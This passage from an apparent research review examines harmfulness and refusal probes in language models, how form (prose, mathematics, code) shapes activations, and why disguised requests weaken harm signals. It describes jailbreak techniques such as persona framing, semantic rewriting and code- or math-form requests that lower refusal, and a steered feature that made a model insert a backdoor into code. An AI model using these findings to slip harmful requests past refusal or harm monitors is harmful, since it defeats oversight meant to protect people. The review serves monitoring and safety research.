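Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and alarming words in a two-by-two experiment, fixing the list of alarming words before looking at any results. Both groups of harmful prompts came from AdvBench, the harmless prompts with alarming words came from XSTest, and the ordinary harmless prompts came from Alpaca. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave these results, with 120 prompts in each group:

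| Prompts | Refusal rate | Average probe score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without them | 8% | 0.035 |

Harmful requests without the listed words had the same refusal rate and nearly the same probe score as those with them. Alarming words mattered more in harmless requests. The model refused 59 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words, even though their average probe score was low, so the words seem to have affected refusal more than they affected the probe score. Some of those refusals may be due to other differences between XSTest and Alpaca.

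Because Qwen refused every harmful prompt, alarming words could not raise its refusal rate on those prompts any further. Kwon therefore repeated the experiment with SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. It refused 66 percent of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59 percent of harmful prompts without them, and 12 percent of harmless prompts with them. Harmfulness again had a much larger effect than wording. If these groups also had 120 prompts each, the 7-point difference between the harmful groups could easily be due to chance. However, wording can affect refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found that adding an unrelated harm word to a request raised refusals by 10 to 49 points across eight models.

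Kwon's probe scores are weaker evidence than the refusal rates. The probe was trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, and both harmful groups came from AdvBench, so a probe that recognised AdvBench's style would also give them similar scores. Style did seem to matter in a separate check with XSTest, where harmful prompts averaged only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench.

The same check also gives better evidence that the probe detects harm. Within XSTest, where both harmful and harmless prompts contain alarming words, the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.79, and the harmless prompts scored 0.21 on average. When Kwon trained the probe on harmful prompts from several sources to make it less dependent on AdvBench, its false alarm rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 12 to 64 percent.

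### Matched sentences in a state-space model

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, controlled the wording more tightly. They filled hand-written sentence templates with pairs of actions of matched length, one harmful and one harmless, so the two requests in each pair differed only in the action. A probe limited to surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

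The main test used Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Such models carry information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. A quantity called the step size controls how much each token changes that state. A harm probe scored 0.95 on the step size and 0.99 on the output that a layer adds to the residual stream. It scored 0.79 and 0.78 on two other quantities that control what enters and leaves the state.

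Wording is less likely to explain the result of this test than of the others, but with a limited set of actions, a probe might learn case by case which ones are harmful. In a harder test, Bosco and Srinivasan held out the most difficult category of XSTest entirely, and the AUROC fell to 0.78. That is still well above chance, and is probably a better estimate than 0.99 of how the probe would do on an unfamiliar kind of request.

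### Probes on an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so a probe's score on one shows how well it can do from wording alone. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, 2026) tested this using 39 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of Olmo 3 7B. It computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm, with Alpaca prompts as the harmless baseline. Near the start of training, the directions already had AUROCs of about 0.9. Even an untrained network gives each token its own vector, which is enough for a probe to pick out words typical of harmful prompts.

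Next, the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. Early scores for some kinds of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores for violence and privacy violations stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewriting must have left some cue in place. Wording may also affect how similar the directions look, since those for violence, drugs and financial crime were already close together before training.

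The most informative test reused the prompts from Wang and colleagues. When Pace and colleagues compared harmful originals with harmless rewrites of the same structure, the untrained network scored near chance, and scores then rose fairly steadily over training. Shared sentence structure can't explain this rise, even though Wang and colleagues' probes had misclassified the same kind of rewrite as harmful. The two findings are compatible because a direction can rank harmful prompts above their rewrites while a fixed cut-off still classifies both as harmful. With the paraphrased rewrites, scores were high again early in training because the paraphrasing had given the harmless prompts a different style from the harmful ones.

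Pace and colleagues also steered the finished chat model with directions from different training checkpoints. The earliest directions made its output incoherent or failed to control refusal reliably. Those from about 100,000 training steps onwards changed refusal rates predictably. The early failures are hard to interpret because activations change so much during training that an early direction may no longer mean anything in the finished model.

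### What a probe result must control for

A probe's score is evidence that it detects meaning only if wording alone could not have produced that score. The most useful control pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same structure and notation and, where possible, the same alarming words. Paraphrasing only one set would create a new difference between them, so any paraphrasing has to apply to both. The two sets also need to match in length, and versions of the same request must not appear in both the training and test data.

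Matching is never perfect, so researchers also need to measure how well a classifier could do using only the remaining differences. Besides the usual check with randomised labels, *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends training the strongest possible classifier on surface differences alone. For encoded requests, this classifier should receive the encoded text itself, including any variable names. An untrained copy of the model is another baseline.

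Test prompts should come from datasets or kinds of harm absent from training. Researchers should also report how the probe performs at a fixed cut-off, because a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer's probes had a near-perfect average AUROC but caught only about 80 percent of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

Even with these controls, a probe's success on encoded requests is more informative than its failure. A transferred probe may fail on formulas only because the familiar words are gone. But trigger words can't explain its success if it still ranks harmful formulas above matched harmless ones when the formulas contain no English.

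## Evidence from neutral content that prose, mathematics and code share representations

A harmfulness probe trained on prose can work on a formula only if the model represents prose and formulas in similar ways. That similarity is harder to test with harmful requests, because alarming words and refusal complicate the results. Several groups have looked for it in neutral material instead, such as sums, syllogisms, short programs and drawings.

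### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model maps different kinds of input, including human languages, arithmetic and code, into one shared space in its middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together whatever their form. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from the separate senses.

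Suppose that $a$ and $b$ have the same meaning in two notations, and that $u$ is an unrelated text in the same notation as $b$. The hypothesis predicts that

$$\text{sim}(h(a), h(b)) > \text{sim}(h(a), h(u))$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two activations. The comparison with $u$ is needed because a similarity score means little by itself in a space with thousands of dimensions.

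English sentences and their Chinese translations passed this test in four models, most clearly in the middle layers. Arithmetic expressions also passed, though the effect faded in later layers. The activation for "5+3" was close to the one for "five plus three", and it was also closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value.

Wu and colleagues also tested a logical notation. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formulas stating who sold, who received and what changed hands. Because each formula shared words with its sentence, they also wrote a version with the two names swapped, which kept the words but changed the meaning. In most of the models, the correct formula was still closer to the sentence, though BLOOM, probably the weakest, did little better than chance. Most of the models' representations of the formulas therefore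 captured who did what to whom. But the formulas contained the words "sell" and "cake", so the test doesn't show that a model can recover the meaning without such words.

The evidence from code is less direct. Wu and colleagues applied the model's final word-choosing step to activations from earlier layers, much as Weng and colleagues did to measure refusal evidence. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured "and", which is how the list would continue in English. Just before the model filled in a function's argument, activations in its earlier layers were closer to the argument's name, such as "start", than to the value that came next. However, whole functions and their descriptions did not have similar representations. Wu and colleagues thought this was because the correspondence between them was "too abstract and non-exact". This exception is worrying because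 a program and a description of its purpose are much like an encoded request and its plain version.

Steering experiments showed that models use these shared representations. In sums such as "4=1+3", adding the difference between the models' representations of the English words "two" and "three" made them write 2 instead of 3 and then append "+1" to correct the total. At the best steering strength, this worked in more than 90 percent of cases. A similar edit with the words "start" and "end" changed how Llama 2 completed a common Python function in up to 67 percent of 159 cases.

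### Eighteen reasoning concepts in six forms

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, compared prose, mathematics and code more systematically. They chose 18 reasoning concepts, such as finding a greatest common divisor or inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" (modus ponens). They wrote three examples of each concept in each of six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They recorded the last token's activation for each of the 324 texts in five base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

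Their first method, representational similarity analysis, asks what makes two activations similar. It has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between the activations for every pair of texts. With 324 texts there are 52,326 pairs.
2. Make a second list for the same pairs, with 0 where both texts express the same concept and 1 where they don't.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. A positive value means that texts about the same concept tend to be closer together.

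Repeating the calculation with "same form" in place of "same concept" measures how strongly notation organises the activations. Each text appears in 323 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Yuan and Su therefore judged significance by shuffling the labels 1,000 times and recalculating.

At the best layer, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.20 for concept, depending on the model, and between 0.43 and 0.53 for form. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap, because the two correlations have different upper limits, both below 1. Only about 5 percent of the pairs share a concept, which limits that correlation to about 0.39 even if every such pair is closer together than every other pair. The limit for form is about 0.64. Concept therefore reached a quarter to a half of its maximum and form two-thirds to four-fifths, so form still organises the representations more strongly, though the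 effect of concept is not trivial.

Yuan and Su also trained probes to identify the concept in one form and applied them unchanged to another. Average accuracy ranged from 33 percent in GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest model, to 60 percent in Mistral-7B. Guessing would give 5.6 percent. This result is encouraging for attempts to transfer a harmfulness probe.

Some of that accuracy may come from cues other than the concept. The training and test sets appear to contain the same problems in different forms, so shared numbers or names could have helped the probes. The average also includes pairs of human languages, which may be easier than pairs of prose and code. Yuan and Su print only one Python example for modus ponens, and its function is named "modus_ponens".

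### The ten-dimensional subspace

If notation accounts for most of the activation, the shared part must be fairly small. To isolate it, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for each concept over all its forms and examples. Every concept appears equally often in every form, so differences in notation largely cancel out. They then found the ten directions along which the 18 concept averages differed most, and called the space spanned by these directions the format-agnostic reasoning subspace. The full activation has 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions.

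Within this subspace, the correlation for concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to its maximum, while the correlation for form fell to 0.12 or less. Some of this change follows from the method, which used the concept labels to choose the directions. A better test used only half of the concepts to find the subspace. The directions still grouped texts about the other half, with correlations of around 0.3, so they capture something more general than the concepts used to find them.

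To test whether the subspace matters to the model's output, Yuan and Su replaced only that part of an activation:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + B^\top B\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

The rows of $B$ are the ten directions. Multiplying by $B^\top B$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. The source and target express the same concept in different forms, for example English and mathematics. The researchers compared the model's ten most likely next tokens before and after the replacement.

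| What they replaced | Share of the top ten tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 44–56% |
| The ten directions with the most variation overall | 60–74% |
| The ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| Ten random directions | about 99% |

Yuan and Su argue that replacing the concept directions does little damage because the information they carry works equally well in either form. But replacing random directions did even less damage. A high score can therefore mean either that the information is interchangeable or that it has little effect on the next token. Removing the concept directions did change the output, but in every model it had a smaller effect than removing five directions associated with form.

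The table shows that the concept directions contain less notation than the directions with the most variation, but not that the model reasons with them. To test that, the researchers could have inserted the subspace activation for a different concept and checked whether the model's continuation followed the new concept. The reported confidence intervals are also puzzling, because in all five models the score for the concept directions lies above its own 95 percent interval.

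### Whether code is further from prose than mathematics is

Yuan and Su's most striking claim comes from replacing the whole activation. The scores below are again the share of the top ten next tokens that stayed the same, averaged over layers.

| Model | English into mathematics | English into Chinese | English into code | Code into mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
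| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

English was three to four times as compatible with mathematics as with code. Yuan and Su attribute this to prose and mathematics usually being declarative (stating what is true), while code is procedural (listing steps to carry out).

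The Chinese column casts doubt on this explanation. An English sentence and its Chinese translation are both declarative and have the same meaning, yet in every model English and Chinese were much less compatible than English and mathematics. If the score measured shared meaning, English and Chinese should have scored at least as high as English and mathematics.

A simpler explanation is that the score partly measures which tokens are likely to come next. When the replacement happens near the end of the network, the model's prediction comes almost entirely from the source text, so the score depends on whether the two texts would have had similar continuations without the replacement. A Chinese sentence tends to continue in Chinese and a Python function in Python, whereas an English sentence and a formula might both continue with a line break or some English. Measuring how much the two texts'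 predictions overlap without any replacement would help separate these explanations, as would repeating the replacement with a source about a different concept.

Yuan and Su also compared the overall geometry of activations, using a score from 0 to 1, and found no such large gap. Pairs drawn from prose, code and mathematics scored 0.76 to 0.83, and pairs of human languages scored 0.75 to 0.87. The scores for prose, code and mathematics average over pairs with and without code, so they could hide a smaller gap. Code may well be further from prose than mathematics is, but the three- to fourfold difference is not a good estimate of how much further.

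### What programs in different languages share

Models seem to represent what a program does separately from the language it is written in. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) looked for "concept layers", where programs that do the same thing have similar activations and where details of syntax are hard to recover from the activations. They compared solutions to the same problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They also replaced variable names with random strings, then ran each program to check that it still worked.

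Both kinds of similarity were high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Probes for grammatical structure did worst within these ranges. The renaming test is useful because it removes the English clues in variable names. Unlike Wu and colleagues, who subtracted the similarity between unrelated sentences, Yin and colleagues did not subtract the similarity between unrelated programs, so some of the similarity they measured may be common to all code. They also used only base models and did not compare code with prose.

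These layer ranges do not carry over to other models. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) studied how two code models process equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops and return statements. One model shared neurons between the languages for all seven pairs of constructs, and the other did so for six. The neurons specific to these constructs were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 in the Qwen model and 6 to 7 in the DeepSeek model. A researcher who tested a transferred probe at only one layer could therefore find a shared representation in one model and miss it in the other.

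The best causal evidence comes from *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026). They gave models a description of a programming task, followed by text that was the same for every task. After the model had processed both, they blocked it from attending to the description while it wrote the program. Of the 26 chat models tested, those best at coding could still write correct programs, so their internal states over the shared text must have encoded the task.

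Christensen and colleagues then tried to change the task by editing that state. To replace a function $f$ with another function $f^*$, they used a difference of means:

$$\Delta = \underset{\lambda}{\text{mean}}\left[\,Z(f^*, \lambda) - Z(f, \lambda)\,\right]$$

$Z(f, \lambda)$ is the average state for function $f$ in programming language $\lambda$. The researchers left the language of the program they wanted to change out of the average, so an edit for a Java program would come entirely from other languages. These edits generally worked nearly as well as edits from the same language. The researchers could also change the programming language separately, and combine the two edits in a prompt that specified neither the function nor the language. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, did not show these effects.

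The same approach worked when the model learned the task from an example program instead of a description. In one test, the researchers copied the state formed after an example into a prompt that didn't contain the example. Gemma-4-31B then wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 attempts. None was identical to the example, so the state held something more abstract than the example's text.

These were recent chat models, unlike Yuan and Su's, and writing correct programs is a more demanding test than predicting similar next tokens. But the main experiments used only four tasks, and the separation was imperfect. For example, an edit taken from Haskell examples and meant to make a model use a loop in Java produced a Java program in a style typical of Haskell. The experiments also concern what a program computes rather than what someone might use it for.

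### Features that respond to both prose and code

The studies so far begin with concepts that the researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, out of a very large collection:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature to work out what it represents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but an average of fewer than 300 were active per token.

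Some of these features respond to a hazard in more than one form. One responded both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of them. It also responded to pictures of people bypassing security measures, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another responded to discussions of backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system, and to pictures of hidden cameras. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened this feature, the model wrote a backdoor into a program, which shows that a feature that responds to a hazard in prose can also cause the model to produce that hazard in code.

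Other features were narrower. One for errors in code responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Features for Python's grammar also responded to Java, which is fairly similar, but not to Haskell. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. A monitor for encoded requests would need features that respond reliably, and a few striking examples can't show that they do.

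Security vulnerabilities are also an easy case. Programmers write about them in English and show them in code, often on the same page, so a model has many chances to learn the connection. It has far fewer chances to learn a connection between a Python function and, say, a request about poison.

Preliminary experiments in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) are more relevant to code that contains no words revealing its subject. The researchers found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to eyes in faces made of keyboard characters, and to eyes in SVG, a code that describes a picture as a list of shapes. They had removed all labels and comments from the SVG code, so it contained circles and coordinates but nothing that named a face.

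The feature responded to the circles for the eyes only if earlier code had drawn the outline of the face. When the researchers put the code for the eyes before the code for the outline, the response disappeared, as expected, since attention can't use later tokens. Similarly, if a harmful request written as a formula explains what its variables stand for only at the end, a harm signal might appear only after the explanation.

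### The prediction for harm

If models represent harm in the same shared space, a harmfulness probe trained on prose should also score harmful formulas and programs higher than harmless ones, probably best in the middle layers. Yuan and Su predict that safety measures developed on English prose will transfer to mathematical notation but may work much less well on code. The difference between mathematics and code is the least certain part of this prediction because of the problems with their compatibility score.

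Their shared subspace comes from reasoning concepts in small base models, and safety training might change it. Such a change would matter less for recognising harm than for refusing, since Weng and colleagues could already detect harm in base models. Form affects activations so strongly that a probe's original cut-off may fail on encoded requests, even if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

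A more basic difficulty is that harm is a different kind of concept from the operations that mathematics and code exist to express, such as finding a common divisor or drawing an inference. Modus ponens is the same inference whatever P and Q stand for, but whether a request is harmful depends on what they stand for. A request about making poison and one about making bread could become the same formula, differing only in how the variables are defined. A model could then represent the shared structure perfectly without representing any harm. Refusal directions do carry over between human languages, but a French translation still names the poison, which a formula may not do.

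The two formulas or programs in a matched pair should therefore differ only in what their variables mean, with that meaning making one of them harmful. An informative test would also vary how explicitly the text states the meaning, from a plain English variable name to a description from which the model has to infer it.

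## Measurements on requests written as code, mathematics or logic

Chua and colleagues came closest to testing whether a harm signal carries over from prose to code. In two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they took the activations for harmful requests written as code and projected them onto directions found in prose. At the end of the prompt, the projections resembled those for harmless prose. But they reported no projections for harmless requests written in the same code form, so the result doesn't show that the models had stopped representing the harm.

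### Four directions from 600 prompts

Chua and colleagues used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Following earlier work, they took two of their four directions from the prompt, with the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and the refusal direction at the template token after it.

The other two come from the answer. These required harmful answers, which the models would normally refuse to give, so the researchers removed the refusal direction to obtain them. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and subtracted:

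$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \qquad\qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

Each $\bar h$ is the average for one kind of answer, and the researchers scaled each difference to unit length. Both averages in the refusal formula come from harmful prompts, so differences in subject matter largely cancel out. In the harmfulness formula, the two kinds of answer also differ in topic and style, and those differences remain after the subtraction.

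The angles between the directions depend on the layer. In Llama, all four directions lay almost along a single axis around layer 12. By layer 27 of 32, the harmfulness and refusal directions had separated, but each prompt direction still pointed roughly the same way as its counterpart in the answer. Qwen's prompt directions stayed nearly perpendicular through most of the network, with cosines between 0.05 and 0.17, and did not converge in the middle layers as Llama's did.

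The separation was less clear during the answer. At layer 27, the angle between the two answer directions was about 74 degrees in Llama (a cosine of 0.27) but only 46 degrees in Qwen (0.69). Layer 27 is almost at the end of Qwen, which has 28 layers. Chua and colleagues found broadly similar relations in Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models, but they report measurements on disguised requests only for Llama and Qwen.

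### Readings for disguised requests

The researchers then took harmful requests that had drawn a harmful answer. Some asked the model to play a character (persona framing), some restated the request in innocent-sounding prose (semantic rewriting), and others presented it as code. The table describes the readings for Llama at layer 27, which the paper plots without listing numbers.

| Request | Harmfulness, end of request | Refusal, end of prompt | Harmfulness, during answer | Refusal, during answer |
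|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | High | High | High | High |
| Plain, harmless | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Harmful, persona framing | High | Low | High | High |
| Harmful, semantic rewriting | Negative | High | High | High |
| Harmful, code form | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |

Persona framing provides the clearest case of a model representing harm without refusing. In an exploratory comparison of attacks, Kwon also found that role-play did not remove the harm reading.

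Chua and colleagues suggest that the model represents semantically rewritten requests as even less harmful than harmless ones, but the negative readings may have other causes. They were strongest in layers 0 to 4 and in the last few layers. The earliest layers have done little processing of a request's meaning, so the readings there probably reflect style or the final token. Some requests may also have become less harmful when rewritten. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), indirect rewording preserved the harmful intent of only 82.4 percent of requests, as rated by a judge model, compared with 92 to 94 percent for paraphrase and translation.

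The high refusal reading for rewritten requests is also odd, because the model answered them. Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse by adding the refusal direction, so a model should tend to refuse requests that activate it. The reading may have been higher than for harmless prompts but still too low to trigger refusal, or layer 27 may come too late to affect the decision. Qwen did not clearly show the same pattern. Its plotted readings for rewritten requests were moderate to high on both prompt directions, although the paper's appendix describes the harmfulness readings for these requests as negative in both models.

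The results for code are more consistent. In Llama, the harmfulness reading at the end of the request stayed near zero in every layer, so choosing a different layer would not have changed the result. In Qwen, requests written as code again overlapped with harmless prompts.

### What a low reading for code can show

Comparing harmful code with harmless prose mixes the effect of harm with the effect of notation. Suppose harmful requests average 4 along the harmfulness direction in prose and 1 in code, while harmless requests average 1 in prose and −2 in code. Harmful requests are 3 points higher than harmless ones in both forms, so the notation has only shifted both groups. Comparing harmful code with harmless prose would show no gap, as if the representation of harm had been lost. Such a shift is plausible, since Yuan and Su found that form organises activations more strongly than meaning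 does.

Even if harmful and harmless code had the same reading on one harm direction, the models could represent the harm along another. Chua and colleagues did not report a probe refitted on code. Llorente-Saguer shows that the direction depends strongly on the method used to find it, even for plain requests. One method used the last token's activation, and another took the largest value of each activation component across all tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, and removing the first left the second essentially intact. A request could therefore have a low reading on one harm direction and a high reading on the other.

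Probing only the last token can also miss harmful requests, and not only in long programs. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), probes on the final prompt token caught at least 96 percent of harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench in three models. The probes also did well on plain requests from SorryBench but missed a substantial fraction of the same requests inside attack templates. Lowering the detection threshold to catch them would have caused more false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

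The reading may also depend heavily on vocabulary. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from harmfulness readings at the final token of a request. At that token, it did worse than a classifier that uses only word frequencies. Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness at the same token, using prompts from two very different collections, so their harmfulness direction may partly track the wording of AdvBench.

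### The effect of selecting successful requests

Chua and colleagues measured only disguised requests that succeeded, and they don't say how many there were. In their separate tests of attack success, requests written as code averaged 0.35 in Llama and 0.42 in Qwen, on a scale from 0 (declining) to 1 (full compliance), so many must have failed or only partly succeeded.

If a high harm reading makes refusal more likely, dropping the failures lowers the average. For a harm reading $h$ and an indicator $s$ that is 1 when the request succeeds,

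$$E[h \mid \text{success}] = E[h] + \frac{\text{Cov}(h, s)}{P(\text{success})}$$

The covariance is negative when higher readings go with more refusals. Suppose 50 code requests have a reading of 4 and another 50 have a reading of 1, and the model answers 10 of the first group and 40 of the second. The average reading is 2.5 for all the requests but 1.6 for the ones the model answers.

Kwon's results suggest that this bias is real but moderate. In an experiment where a small Qwen model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts, the harm reading predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. Selection is unlikely to fully explain the result for code, because Chua and colleagues selected the persona requests in the same way and those kept a high harm reading. Readings for the failed code requests would still be useful, because high ones would mean that the models can recognise harm in code at least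 some of the time.

### The notation or the task

Rewriting a request as code usually changes the task as well as the notation, because the new request asks the model to write or complete a program. Either change could lower the readings, and Chua and colleagues did not separate their effects.

A model may refuse a harmful request less often when it treats the request as a programming job, even if the harmful content is stated openly. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of collections of prompts about malicious code, cites an unpublished benchmark of 13 coding models by the same researchers. The models nearly always refused to explain something harmful in words, but their refusal rates were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower when they were asked to write a program that would do it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCloak*, found that presenting requests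 as engineering work lowered refusal in five open models even when alarming words remained, and shifted activations towards those typical of writing code.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects for look-alike letters, in the same two models that Chua and colleagues studied. They sent the sentence that introduces an encoding, first with unaltered text and then with altered letters. The table gives the harm gap in each case.

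| Model | Plain request | Introductory sentence, plain text | Introductory sentence, altered letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The introductory sentence caused most of the loss in Llama but almost none in Qwen, where the letters caused it. These figures can't be carried over directly to code, because Llama's gap closed when it refused harmless requests, whereas the code requests that Chua and colleagues measured got harmful answers. They do show that the same wrapper can affect the two models very differently. A test for code would need harmful and harmless requests in three versions: plain, in plain words inside the programming task, and fully in code.

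### Harm signals during the answer

Persona requests and rewritten requests produced strong harmfulness readings once the model was answering. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful.

A simpler explanation is that the reading reflects the words in the text. Kwon measured the harm reading at the start of a reply while controlling how the reply began. An attack that opened the reply with words of agreement lowered the reading from 2.80 to 0.22, but a harmless opening that did not express agreement lowered it further, to −0.82. Because the reading at that point depended heavily on the opening words, it is not evidence of what had happened to the model's representation of the request. A high reading during a harmful answer could still be useful to a monitor.

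The apparent return of refusal needs even more caution. Because of how Chua and colleagues built the answer directions, the average harmful answer must score higher for refusal than the average harmless one whenever the two directions overlap:

$$v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}} \cdot (\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}) = \lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert \, \cos\theta$$

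Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two answer directions. At layer 27 in Llama, the difference along the refusal direction is 27 percent of the full distance between the averages. At the same layer in Qwen, it is 69 percent. Some of the apparent late attempt to refuse may therefore be the harm signal measured again.

The readings for code were weaker, and Chua and colleagues describe them in two ways. In their main analysis and layer-by-layer results, answers to code requests have a moderate harm signal, distinct from that of harmless answers. When they later discuss HARC, their fine-tuning method, they group these answers with harmless ones and say the models treat them as fully benign. The first description fits the reported measurements better. The refusal reading is less certain, because the appendix reports negative values for code answers in Llama's late layers, including layer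 27, where the main plot shows moderate activation. The two may differ because the main plot measures each kind of answer at the token where its signal peaks.

A weaker signal does not necessarily mean weaker recognition of harm, because a harmful program might score lower than harmful prose simply for being a program. The example answers that Chua and colleagues print from the set used to build the answer directions are in prose, but requests in code form often get a program in reply. Without answers to harmless code requests, it is also unclear how much of the moderate signal comes from harm and how much from code in general.

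### A harmful concept that forms only in the answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes late recognition in more detail, in a case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated the model's MLP layers with a network of 30 million features, traced which features influenced each word of the output, and tested some of these links by changing features in the original model.

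The prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make the weapon. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. It wrote the hidden word, gave some of the requested information, and refused in the next sentence.

The model wrote the word without first combining its letters into the concept of the weapon. Separate features computed different letters in parallel, and each made its part of the word more likely. A probe for harm at the end of the prompt would have detected little, even though the model then solved the puzzle correctly.

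The model still only partly recognized the harmful request after the word appeared. Two features related to harmful requests or refusal were active at that point, but at only about 30 and 10 percent of their strength on the plain request. The features for making the weapon became strongly active, at roughly 80 percent of their usual strength, only when the model restated the request in its own words. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had represented the weapon and the request for instructions but had not connected them.

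An intervention supports this explanation. When the researchers strongly activated a feature for making the weapon as soon as the model wrote the word, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse at once. Activating more general features for the weapon raised the chance of refusal to at most 6 percent. A program that names a dangerous object in one place and describes what to do with it in another could create a similar problem, because the model might represent both parts but not the harmful combination.

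The same study found that features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, responded mostly to ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining. These features fed into more general features for harmful requests, which typically responded when a person asked for something harmful in a conversation. Lindsey and colleagues propose that pretraining creates the specific features and later training connects them to the general ones. These results suggest that a request written as code might fail to trigger refusal because it activates a specific feature but doesn't look enough like a harmful request in a conversation to activate a general one.

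This result comes from one prompt in one model, and a word puzzle is closer to a cipher than to code. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples come from those successes. The method also can't directly show why a feature stays inactive, which is the main question when a model fails to recognise harm.

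### Mathematics and logic

Mathematics and logic still lack even a result like the one for code. A search of preprints in December 2026 found no study that compared a chat model's own activations on harmful and harmless requests when both were written in mathematics or both in logic.

Other studies also lack harmless requests for comparison. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform a request, chosen from a curated collection of 419. The papers on code, mathematics and logic included no transformed harmless requests. They therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in these notations, and they provide no controls for later researchers to reuse.

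In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring whether representations of harm survive translation into mathematics. They found an average cosine similarity of 0.27 between plain requests and their mathematical versions, but they used a separate sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, instead of the chat models they were testing. The figure therefore can't show whether a chat model recognises the harm. They also made no comparison with harmless requests, whose representations might change just as much when rewritten as mathematics.

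The indirect evidence does not settle whether a harm signal survives translation into these forms. Wu and colleagues' results for logical formulas make some transfer plausible, but nobody seems to have used harmful requests to test Yuan and Su's prediction that safety measures transfer better to mathematics than to code. The Claude case also suggests that a reading taken at the end of a formula could come before the model has pieced together what the symbols stand for.

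## Harmfulness probes applied to ciphers and altered characters

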